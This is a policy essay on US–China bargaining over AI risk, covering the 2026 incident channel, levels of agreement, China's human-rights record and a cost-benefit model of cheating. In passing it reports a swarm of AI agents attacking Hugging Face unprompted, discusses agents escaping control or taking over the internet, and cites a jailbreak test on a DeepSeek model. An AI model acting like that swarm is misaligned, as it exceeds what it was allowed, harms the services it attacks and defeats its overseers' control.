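# Bargaining with authoritarian states on AI risk: when it is justified and where its limits lie

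## What a bargain on AI risk contains, and who the parties are

In September 2026 Xi Jinping, the president of China, spent three days in Washington with Donald Trump. The two governments announced afterwards that they had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up an incident channel, a line through which each government would warn the other of serious AI accidents or attacks. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The AI agreement was part of a package that included tariff reductions, Chinese purchases of American coal and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

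Even a deal as modest as a line for warnings is worth arguing about because the other party is China, an authoritarian state. Its people cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and no independent court or free press constrains those rulers. Its government imprisons dissidents and persecutes minorities. But China also builds some of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI), and democracies that want to reduce the dangers of such models may need promises from its government. When is a democracy justified in seeking those promises, and what must it refuse to give in return?

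A bargain here is any exchange of commitments between governments, from a hotline to a treaty. Governments can bargain without trust or friendship, and the September agreement implied little of either. On the day the governments published it, CBS News reported, Trump told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He added that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

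### The dangers that cross borders

The case for dealing with Beijing at all rests on the factual claim that some of the harm AI could do in one country would begin in another. Three dangers come up repeatedly.

One risk is loss of control over AI agents. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, running programs and using online services with little or no human supervision. Control is lost when an agent pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. The worry grows with the system's ability. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a November 2026 essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control with superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. One can doubt that prediction,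 but an agent would need much less ability to cross borders. If it escapes supervision in one country's data centre, it can reach any computer on the internet, and other governments have no say in how carefully the developer watched it.

AI-aided cyberattacks are a more familiar risk. A model that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them lets a small group attempt what once took a skilled team, and hospitals, banks and power companies across the world run much of the same software. The victim also may not know whether an attack came from a foreign army, a criminal gang or an AI agent that nobody was controlling. The risk that a government will guess wrong and retaliate against the wrong party is the strongest practical argument for an incident channel.

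The fear about AI-aided biological weapons is that a model could give expert guidance to someone who wants to make or modify a dangerous pathogen, helping them choose an organism and troubleshoot their lab work. How much this would help a person without laboratory skills is still disputed. If it would help a lot, one country's rules would not be enough to protect anyone, because epidemics cross borders and no government can recall a capable model once a developer anywhere has published it for free download.

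The two governments' reasons to cooperate vary with the danger. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a plague or from an AI agent that no one controls, but each suspects the other of carrying out cyberattacks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and the official who has spoken most about the talks, said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were already in use in cyberattacks. The best defence he offered was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A bargain on loss of control can therefore appeal to a common interest, but one on cyberattack has to restrain the governments that sign it.

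### Four levels of bargain

What a government might ask of another falls into four levels, and each asks more than the one before.

The lightest bargain is an exchange of information and warnings, in which each side promises to tell the other certain things but gives up nothing it wants to build. The September incident channel is an example, and it shows how little such a promise can contain. The White House gave no date for the channel to open, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). It also didn't specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose, so a government could keep quiet about an accident without breaking any stated rule.

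The next component is joint technical safety work, in which scientists and engineers from the two sides develop tests for dangerous behaviour together, or run the same tests on the same models and compare results. Some governments already do this with each other, but without China. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several others launched a network of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, and the members have since run joint testing exercises. The risk is that people who know how to find a model's weak points also know something about how to exploit them.

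Mutual limits on development are a much bigger step, because each government promises that it and its companies will not build certain systems or go past some threshold. A threshold could be an ability that a model shows in tests, or an amount of compute, meaning the advanced chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. No two governments have agreed to such limits, but scientists have proposed them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, signed a statement of "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Unlike a warning line, limits like these need verification, which means that each party can check whether the other is keeping the agreement.

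The furthest-reaching commitment is joint enforcement against others. The parties agree to stop third countries or companies from doing what they have themselves agreed not to do, by withholding chips, by sanctions, or in the extreme case by force. In nuclear policy, for example, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and China and Russia voted in favour. For AI, joint enforcement exists only in proposals, including treaty text on superintelligence that researchers have drafted.

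The moral stakes rise with how much a bargain demands. An official who answers a warning from Beijing over a hotline does nothing to anyone in China or elsewhere. But a democracy that joins the Chinese Communist Party in policing the rest of the world's computing shares responsibility for how the Party uses that power. An objection that is decisive against joint enforcement may therefore be weak against a hotline, and a person can consistently accept a hotline and reject joint enforcement.

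### Why China, and what its government does

China is the main party to bargain with because it is second to the United States in AI. Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said some people put it at two. He has every reason to exaggerate, but even if he is right, the United States would delay a dangerous kind of system by a year or two at most if it alone held back. China is weaker in chips, where Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind", but its models can still spread widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its name with low-cost systems, and Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. What Chinese developers choose to publish, and what their government lets them publish, therefore affects people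 outside China too.

The Chinese government has a long and well-documented record of repression, most gravely in Xinjiang, a region in the far west. From 2017 the authorities there detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim peoples in camps that Beijing calls vocational training centres. Outside estimates commonly put the total at a million people or more. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment that found the allegations of torture and ill-treatment in the camps credible and concluded that the detentions may constitute crimes against humanity. Beijing rejects this and says that everyone in the centres had "graduated" by the end of 2019, but courts in Xinjiang have also sentenced very many people to long terms in ordinary prisons. The authorities used computing in this repression from the start. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered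 a police app from the region and found that it fed a system which flagged people for investigation for such things as using too much electricity.

Censorship affects everyone in China. The state blocks most large foreign news and social-media sites. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 50 journalists in Chinese prisons in its December 2024 census, more than in any other country. Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have also required companies that offer it to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a public chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen massacre frankly would break them. This complicates any negotiation, because Chinese officials who speak of making AI safe may mean keeping it under human control, keeping it politically obedient, or both. An agreement that doesn't define "safe AI" could cover both meanings.

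The Chinese state has also imprisoned lawyers who might otherwise hold it to its own laws. In a sweep that began in July 2015, police detained or questioned some 300 rights lawyers and activists. One of them, Wang Quanzhang, later served four and a half years for subversion. In April 2023 a court sentenced the legal scholar Xu Zhiyong to 14 years and the lawyer Ding Jiaxi to 12 on the same charge.

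All of this bears on the AI talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese agencies in earlier talks with Washington included the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and censor. Human-rights groups want Western governments to press Beijing over this record when they negotiate. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) listed human rights among the subjects on which Congress could pressure the White House.

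Russia is also authoritarian. Its consent would matter to an agreement on military uses of AI or cyberattack, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and a long history of hacking other countries' networks. It would hardly matter to an agreement on who trains the most capable models, because Russia has no frontier AI developer. Russia has also shown little interest in rules. It was among the handful of states that voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Vladimir Putin did meet with Trump and Xi in November 2026, the first time all three had met. They agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

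### The record, from Bletchley to Shenzhen

The public argument over whether to deal with Beijing on AI began before any deal existed. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing regards AI as a tool of state control and national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Sunak answered that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had already argued that the government could not keep the British public safe if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology.

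Each side got part of what it wanted. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement of concern about frontier AI. On the second day a smaller group, without China, endorsed a plan for governments to test models before release. Sunak had in effect included everyone in the shared statements but reserved the technical work for friendly governments.

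Two weeks later Xi met Joe Biden near San Francisco, and they agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to a chronology from Fudan University in Shanghai. Geopolitechs describes the Chinese side as treating the dialogue as another way to stabilize the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the American side, under the National Security Council and the State Department, came to manage a specific risk. If that description is right, it matters for any later bargain, because a government that values the talks mainly for their effect on the relationship can be content for them to continue indefinitely without a result.

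They did produce one result, or at least the same diplomacy did. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington gave up nothing, since it had already declared this policy in 2022. The commitment was new for China, and came six months after an American official publicly urged Beijing and Moscow to match the American pledge. Neither side offered a way to check the other's command systems.

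The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office in January 2025, and under Trump the two governments at first moved apart. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn, Xi promoted a plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, that would set rules for all countries. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* noted that the United States was rejecting efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. Trump had flown home before the leaders met.

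The bilateral talks revived in a tense atmosphere when Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported this alongside new sanctions and the prosecution of a Californian mayor as a Chinese agent. Bessent nonetheless announced from Beijing that the two countries would draw up a protocol on AI safety. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he explained that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", which is one answer to the dispute over whether to build up an advantage first or deal now. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed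 on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. He spoke of "common welfare" and the progress of civilisation but did not mention a protocol.

In September, the US government's public rhetoric on AI contradicted its private diplomacy with China. On the 9th, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent had warned "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. By the 24th, Roytburg was reporting that the two governments had just held an AI dialogue, while Trump continued to reject guardrails in public.

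The agreement followed on the 25th and 26th, and the two governments described it differently. The White House announced a "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, and a channel to help de-escalate serious incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI, since he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. His officials now use it for all AI, not only for systems beyond human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to adopt the term. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a mechanism for communicating about AI-related incidents. On the name, it said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, stopping short of agreeing to use it. The name is trivial, but governments that publish different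 accounts of what they agreed to call something may also differ about what they have promised to do.

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to the summary of the Treasury's text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and to establish a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents involving either nation's models. These are all forms of information exchange, though the part on testing moves towards joint technical work, and none would slow AI development in either country. Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences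 between the two countries, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel, promised more than six weeks earlier, was working.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on the 20th that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Much of what armies want AI for, from picking out single targets to shooting down incoming drones, would fall under the first version but not the second. VOA found that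 no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That phrase, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), does not single out armed forces.

If written down, this would be the first step towards a mutual limit beyond nuclear weapons, though it would restrict only how armies use AI, not what anyone develops. Without a written text, it is closer to a shared sentiment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would still be "involved" in that case, so a promise of human involvement would not rule it out.

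At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Days later, back in Washington, he took a new position, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reported no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held the separate session that the White House had promised by November. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two presidents' next chance to explain it is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

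## When a deal is better than rivalry

Whether the United States should want more from Beijing than November's unwritten understanding depends on what would happen without a further agreement. No agreement with China will make AI safe, and the Chinese government could break any agreement it signs. But rivalry is dangerous too, so a deal that sometimes fails can still be better than none. A deal that both sides keep can also be worse than none if it does a lot of harm and adds very little safety. Comparing the expected losses with and without a deal shows which kind it is.

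### The break-even condition

Suppose a democracy can either sign a particular agreement or carry on competing. Six quantities matter to the choice:

- r is the chance of a catastrophe, such as an engineered plague or a disastrous loss of control over AI agents, if the rivalry continues.
- d is the chance of the same catastrophe if both sides sign the deal and keep it.
- V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe.
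- c is the chance that the rival cheats and nobody notices. A cheat goes on building what it promised not to build, so the chance of catastrophe returns to r.
- L is what the democracy loses by falling behind a cheat.
- h is the harm that the deal does in any case, for instance by lending prestige to a government that persecutes people.

The condition below requires V, L and h to be in the same units, which is a strong assumption. Some philosophers deny that a harm like h can be measured this way, and for readers who agree with them, the condition is at most a partial answer.

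Under rivalry the expected loss is the chance of catastrophe times what the catastrophe would destroy, or rV. Under a deal there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − c the rival keeps its word, and the expected loss from catastrophe is dV. With probability c it cheats, the expected loss goes back to rV, and the democracy loses L as well. It bears the harm h either way. The deal is therefore better when

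(1 − c)dV + c(rV + L) + h < rV

Multiplying out and moving everything that contains c to the left gives

c[(r − d)V + L] < (r − d)V − h

The bracket on the left is positive as long as the deal makes catastrophe less likely, so one can divide by it:

c < [(r − d)V − h] / [(r − d)V + L]

The numerator is what the democracy gains from a deal that both sides keep, minus the harm. The denominator is what it loses if the rival cheats, which is the extra safety plus its place in the race. The deal is worth signing if the chance of undetected cheating is no higher than this fraction.

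Suppose, for illustration, that r is 10%, d is 4%, V is 100, L is 9 and h is 1. The deal then removes six percentage points of risk, worth 6 units, and the fraction is (6 − 1) / (6 + 9), or one third. The democracy should sign if it thinks the chance of undetected cheating is below one third. If falling behind would be much worse, with L at 24, the fraction drops to 5/30, or one sixth.

Two officials can share the same values, agree on r, d, V and h, and agree that there is a one-in-four chance that China would cheat undetected, yet reach opposite conclusions about a deal. If one puts L at 9, she should sign because the highest chance of cheating she can accept is a third, while a colleague who puts L at 24 should refuse because that limit falls to a sixth. Much of the public quarrel over dealing with China is similar, in that people who sound as if they disagree about principles often disagree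 about the size of one of these numbers.

The size of the danger matters even more. If r is 2% and d is 1%, with L again at 9 and h at 1, the deal gains 1 unit of safety and does 1 unit of harm, so the fraction is zero. Someone with these beliefs should turn down the deal even if the other side were certain to keep it.

The condition is crude. It treats c as fixed, although a government is more likely to cheat when it has more to gain. It also ignores cheating that the democracy catches in time, assuming that the democracy can then go back to competing and lose little. How inspectors could catch cheating is a separate problem. The bargain must also be worth signing for China, which will make its own calculation, with its own fears about what America might do in secret.

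### What it would cost to fall behind

Few people put L higher than Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American developer of frontier AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He expects AI to become something like a country of a hundred million geniuses in a data centre, of whom a government could put ten million to work on weapons research and another ten million on making drones. If he is right, falling behind might be nearly as bad as the catastrophe. With L at 100 and the other figures as in the first example, the democracy should refuse to sign if the chance of undetected cheating is above 5/106, or just under 5%.

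Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the military case in more detail. It notes that the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the paper argues, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American power grids and other infrastructure.

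Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic is treating articles of faith as facts. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he replied that technologies with many uses spread slowly, as he had found for more than ten of them in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Electricity took decades to change armies, and its effects on communications, transport and logistics mattered more than the equivalents of today's drone swarms. He also sees no sign that China would put AI to use faster than the United States. Chinese businesses, for example, have taken up cloud computing at half the American rate.

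If Ding is right, L is small. Cutting it from 24 to 3 in the example raises the break-even chance of cheating from one sixth to five ninths, which makes the deal much easier to accept. But Ding also doubts that transformative AI is close, which weakens the case for a deal because it shrinks the danger that a deal would remove. If the deal removes only two percentage points of risk instead of six, the break-even chance falls to one fifth. His argument is therefore a good reason not to rush to get ahead of China, but a weaker reason to sign limits on development.

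Ding's history also fits some dangers better than others. An army has to retrain its soldiers and buy equipment before a new technology helps it, but an AI agent that escapes onto the internet doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Slow adoption should therefore lower L much more than r. Ding allowed that AI might spread faster than electricity if AI systems become able to build better ones (recursive self-improvement). By September, Amodei was claiming that this had begun across the industry. If he is right, the comparison with electricity is weaker than it was in May.

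Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics also win wars, and Amodei's argument works only if AI is powerful enough to outweigh them all. Bauschard then asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI that powerful. This also seems right to me as a point about the numbers, or at least hard to escape. Anyone who believes a three-year lead would settle any war is describing systems that would be extremely dangerous to lose control of, and so should set r high along with L.

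Amodei is alarmed by a Chinese lead partly because China is "currently autocratic" and runs a high-tech surveillance state. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that how a government treats its own people does not prove what it would do to other countries. This is correct, so a high estimate of L needs separate evidence about Chinese conduct abroad. Anthropic cites China's hacking of foreign companies and government agencies and its sale of surveillance technology to other autocrats. Those are serious harms, but they fall far short of conquest. Repression at home is better evidence about h and c. It raises h, because a deal may help the police who carry out the repression, and it probably raises c, because a government that jails journalists and lawyers will find it easier to hide a secret project.

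There is also a gap in the comparison itself, and it makes rivalry look better than it is. So far the democracy loses L only if it signs a deal and the other side cheats. But a country can also lose an open race. Let q be the chance that the democracy falls behind if it goes on competing. The expected loss under rivalry is then rV + qL, and the condition becomes

c < [(r − d)V − h + qL] / [(r − d)V + L]

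With L at 100 and q at 10%, also an invented figure, the break-even chance of cheating rises from just under 5% to about 14%. As L grows, the break-even chance approaches q. For someone who fears falling behind above all, the choice therefore depends mainly on whether China is more likely to cheat undetected under a deal or to win the race without one. Anthropic has no reason to think that q is tiny, since in the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies exploit gaps in American controls, catch up and even overtake.

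### Whether to build a lead first

Anthropic wants the United States to secure a large lead over China before negotiating anything ambitious. The company does not oppose talks with Beijing on AI safety, but it thinks their prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It wants the American government to tighten controls on chip exports and to stop Chinese companies from training cheap models on the answers of better American ones (distillation). It thinks the United States and its allies could then lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May the company thought that American models were at least several months ahead and that chips offered a chance to extend the lead. It cited an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

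A lead would make a deal safer to sign. If China starts two years behind and cheats for a year, it is still behind when the United States finds out, so L is lower. In the example with L at 24 and a one-in-four chance of cheating, the deal's expected loss is 12.5 units, against 10 for rivalry, so the democracy should refuse. If a long lead cuts L to 4, the deal's expected loss falls to 7.5, making it the better choice. But the democracy remains in the rivalry while it builds the lead. In this example, waiting for the better deal is worthwhile only if the wait adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

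Anthropic replies that a long lead would make the rivalry itself less dangerous. It argues that when companies are neck and neck, they feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. As evidence, it points to Chinese developers. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of last year. And when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting round safeguards on a DeepSeek model, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These worrying figures show that Chinese developers were less careful, but not that a close race was the cause. As ChinAI noted, a well-known theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues found that adding competitors makes things worse at low levels of capability but can have the opposite effect at high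 levels, when teams keep their progress private. Whether a long American lead would lower the risk is an open question.

The lead also changes China's calculation, which is a more serious difficulty. If the United States is two years ahead and cheats, China may never catch up, so China's L rises as America's falls. A deal that fixes everyone's pace would also keep China in second place, which Beijing will count among the deal's harms. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to chips. Ding raises the same problem and adds that some proposals for checking an agreement rely on chips that can report how they are used. China is less likely to accept such chips from a country that restricts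 chip access to hold it back. He grants that the controls may be worth keeping despite this drawback, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second. They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. In terms of the condition, the threat makes rivalry worse for China, so a deal looks better by comparison. This could persuade Beijing to negotiate. But a government that signs because of a threat has a reason to cheat as soon as the threat weakens, so the threat may also raise c.

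Amodei's position has moved since May, though less than the headlines suggested. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing, meaning that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were recursive self-improvement and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet. He proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

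An Anthropic co-founder wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the United States and ...", but that slowing down globally "will require cooperation with China". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that American companies should not slow down while Chinese ones are free to advance, and that the United States should keep its chip controls. He wanted the first agreements with Beijing to be narrow, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could follow. He thought a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

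The September essay and the May paper therefore differ on what a bargain might contain. In May, Anthropic spoke of dialogue with Chinese experts on shared risks, and its proposals for governments were mostly about staying ahead. By September, Amodei was willing to consider limits on development that both governments would accept. He had raised his estimate of r but had not lowered his estimate of L, and he still held that strength comes first. He had already called chip controls "existentially important" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from early 2025, and he has defended them in every major statement on China since.

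But his timetable has a problem. The Indian Express reports him as saying that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits. If he is also right that a swarm of agents could seize the internet within a year, much of the danger will come before those negotiations. He could answer that governments can make narrow deals earlier, and that a country with a year's lead can meanwhile spend some months on extra testing and still be ahead. I think this only partly solves the problem. He does not want American companies to slow down so much that China overtakes them, so the size of the lead limits how long they can spend on extra testing, and by his own account they need much of that time now.

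In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wrote mostly about American law, including a proposed domestic speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He repeated that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the incident channel agreed in September.

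The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank in Washington, thinks waiting is riskier. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, it argued that time is the scarce resource in AI safety and that the two governments could start creating more of it at once. It wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and then ask outright whether Beijing would consider slowing down. It also proposed five results for the talks: an emergency line, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by the two presidents.

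None of the five would have obliged anyone to slow down, which makes the proposal easy to defend. A government can explore a limit on development without risking L, the loss it would suffer if it accepted a limit and the other side cheated. The think tank can therefore recommend talks to people who would reject the treaty those talks might one day produce. But the lack of obligation also keeps the gain small. In September the governments agreed on a warning line and further talks, but they announced no definition of a security threat and no common plan for pacing, so d is still close to r.

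### Whether Beijing would slow down

"We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a strong argument against pausing alone. If the United States stops and China has promised nothing, most of the danger remains and the United States may lose L as well. Amodei and Bauschard agree with him on this point. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds the qualification that an American slowdown would also slow China, in part because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as Anthropic believes, a short slowdown would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than Bessent implies.

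But Bessent's remark does not apply to a pause that both countries accept. To argue against such a pause, he would also have to claim that China would refuse it or break it. If cheating were certain, c would be 1, and no deal that required giving anything up could pass the test. Bessent offered no evidence that c is close to 1.

Asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Both were responding to a proposal that combined a slowdown with continued chip controls on China. In a separate essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political system. He also cited the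 abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a risk to Chinese infrastructure. In the statements KPBS reported, neither the officials nor the newspaper accepted or ruled out a mutual slowdown.

Other Chinese statements leave somewhat more room for a deal. In a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control". In a post that many observers read as a list of Beijing's conditions for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked both sides to separate security threats from technological competition. It also demanded that Washington first prove that any rules would bind American companies, with third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met much of the second demand, since American developers face state investigations and Illinois will require independent audits from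 2028. It also mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. So China publicly favours controls on dangerous AI and objects to controls on China. It has not promised to slow down, though Bessent's statement that it "won't" is a prediction.

It may still be a good prediction. *China is scared of AI* (Chan 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers and companies think AI is a long way from being able to escape human control, because they have less computing power and their progress has been slower. Officials in Beijing worry more about fake videos of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and social unrest. If so, their r is low, and they could reject a limit on development for the same reason as the official above with a 2% risk. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap. But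 Chan also sees growing concern in Beijing about cyberattacks and runaway systems, so r could change. A frank briefing about what American agents did to Hugging Face might change it more than any trade concession.

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues for cooperation because neither country would survive a catastrophe that kills everyone, so each has a selfish reason to keep a deal that prevents one. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the Party wants above all to stay in power, and that an AI that caused chaos across China would threaten its rule. If Beijing sees it this way, c should be lower than its general record of keeping promises would suggest.

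A shared interest in survival lowers the chance of cheating only when each side thinks its own cheating is dangerous, and a government can fear an AI catastrophe while trusting itself not to cause one. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders believe they have their own developers under control, and fear that an American company will rush out a model under pressure from investors. Such a government would be very glad to see America slow down but would have much less reason to slow down itself, since it does not believe its own secret project would end the world. American officials can reason the same way.

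Some of the people who build the models share this suspicion. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps working because, if he stopped, "other companies' models would develop all the same". He particularly does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's blog is poor evidence of what the Chinese state would do, but his reasoning is the same as Bessent's. If both countries reason this way, they will both race, even if each would prefer that neither did. An agreement that each side could check is meant to let both avoid this outcome.

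The harshest critics think no such agreement is possible. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the power that AI could give a state, which means a high L. In another paper, its publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, explains why it expects verification to fail. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI can't be counted as missiles can. It is an ability with countless uses, and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, energy and talent.

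This objection is serious against a treaty that tried to cap "AI". It has less force against a limit on physical things such as chips and factories, which an inspector could at least look for, and almost no force against a bargain that caps nothing.

### Deals that pass on a pessimist's figures

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best example of such a bargain. A person who designs a dangerous virus with the help of AI still needs the genetic material, which specialist companies make to order. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. Many companies do this voluntarily, but some do not, and about 34% of the world's providers are in China. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that Washington and Beijing should both require screening.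 Compliance would be relatively easy to verify, and the burden would fall on DNA providers, so neither country would have to slow its AI development.

For a deal like this, L is close to zero. Suppose, again with invented figures, that screening lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9%, that the United States would lose 0.5 if China cheated, and that the harm of the deal is 0.1. The break-even chance of cheating is then 0.9/1.5, or 60%, so an official who thinks China is more likely than not to cheat could still sign. But the gain is limited, because one careless supplier can undo the work of all the others. A country that screens badly might take away most of the benefit without meaning to cheat.

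Researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Beijing, would be suspicious even here. They argue that China exploits cooperation on public goods, which are benefits that everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. Where this is true, the democracy gives something away and gets little back, which raises c and may also raise L if it gives away useful know-how.

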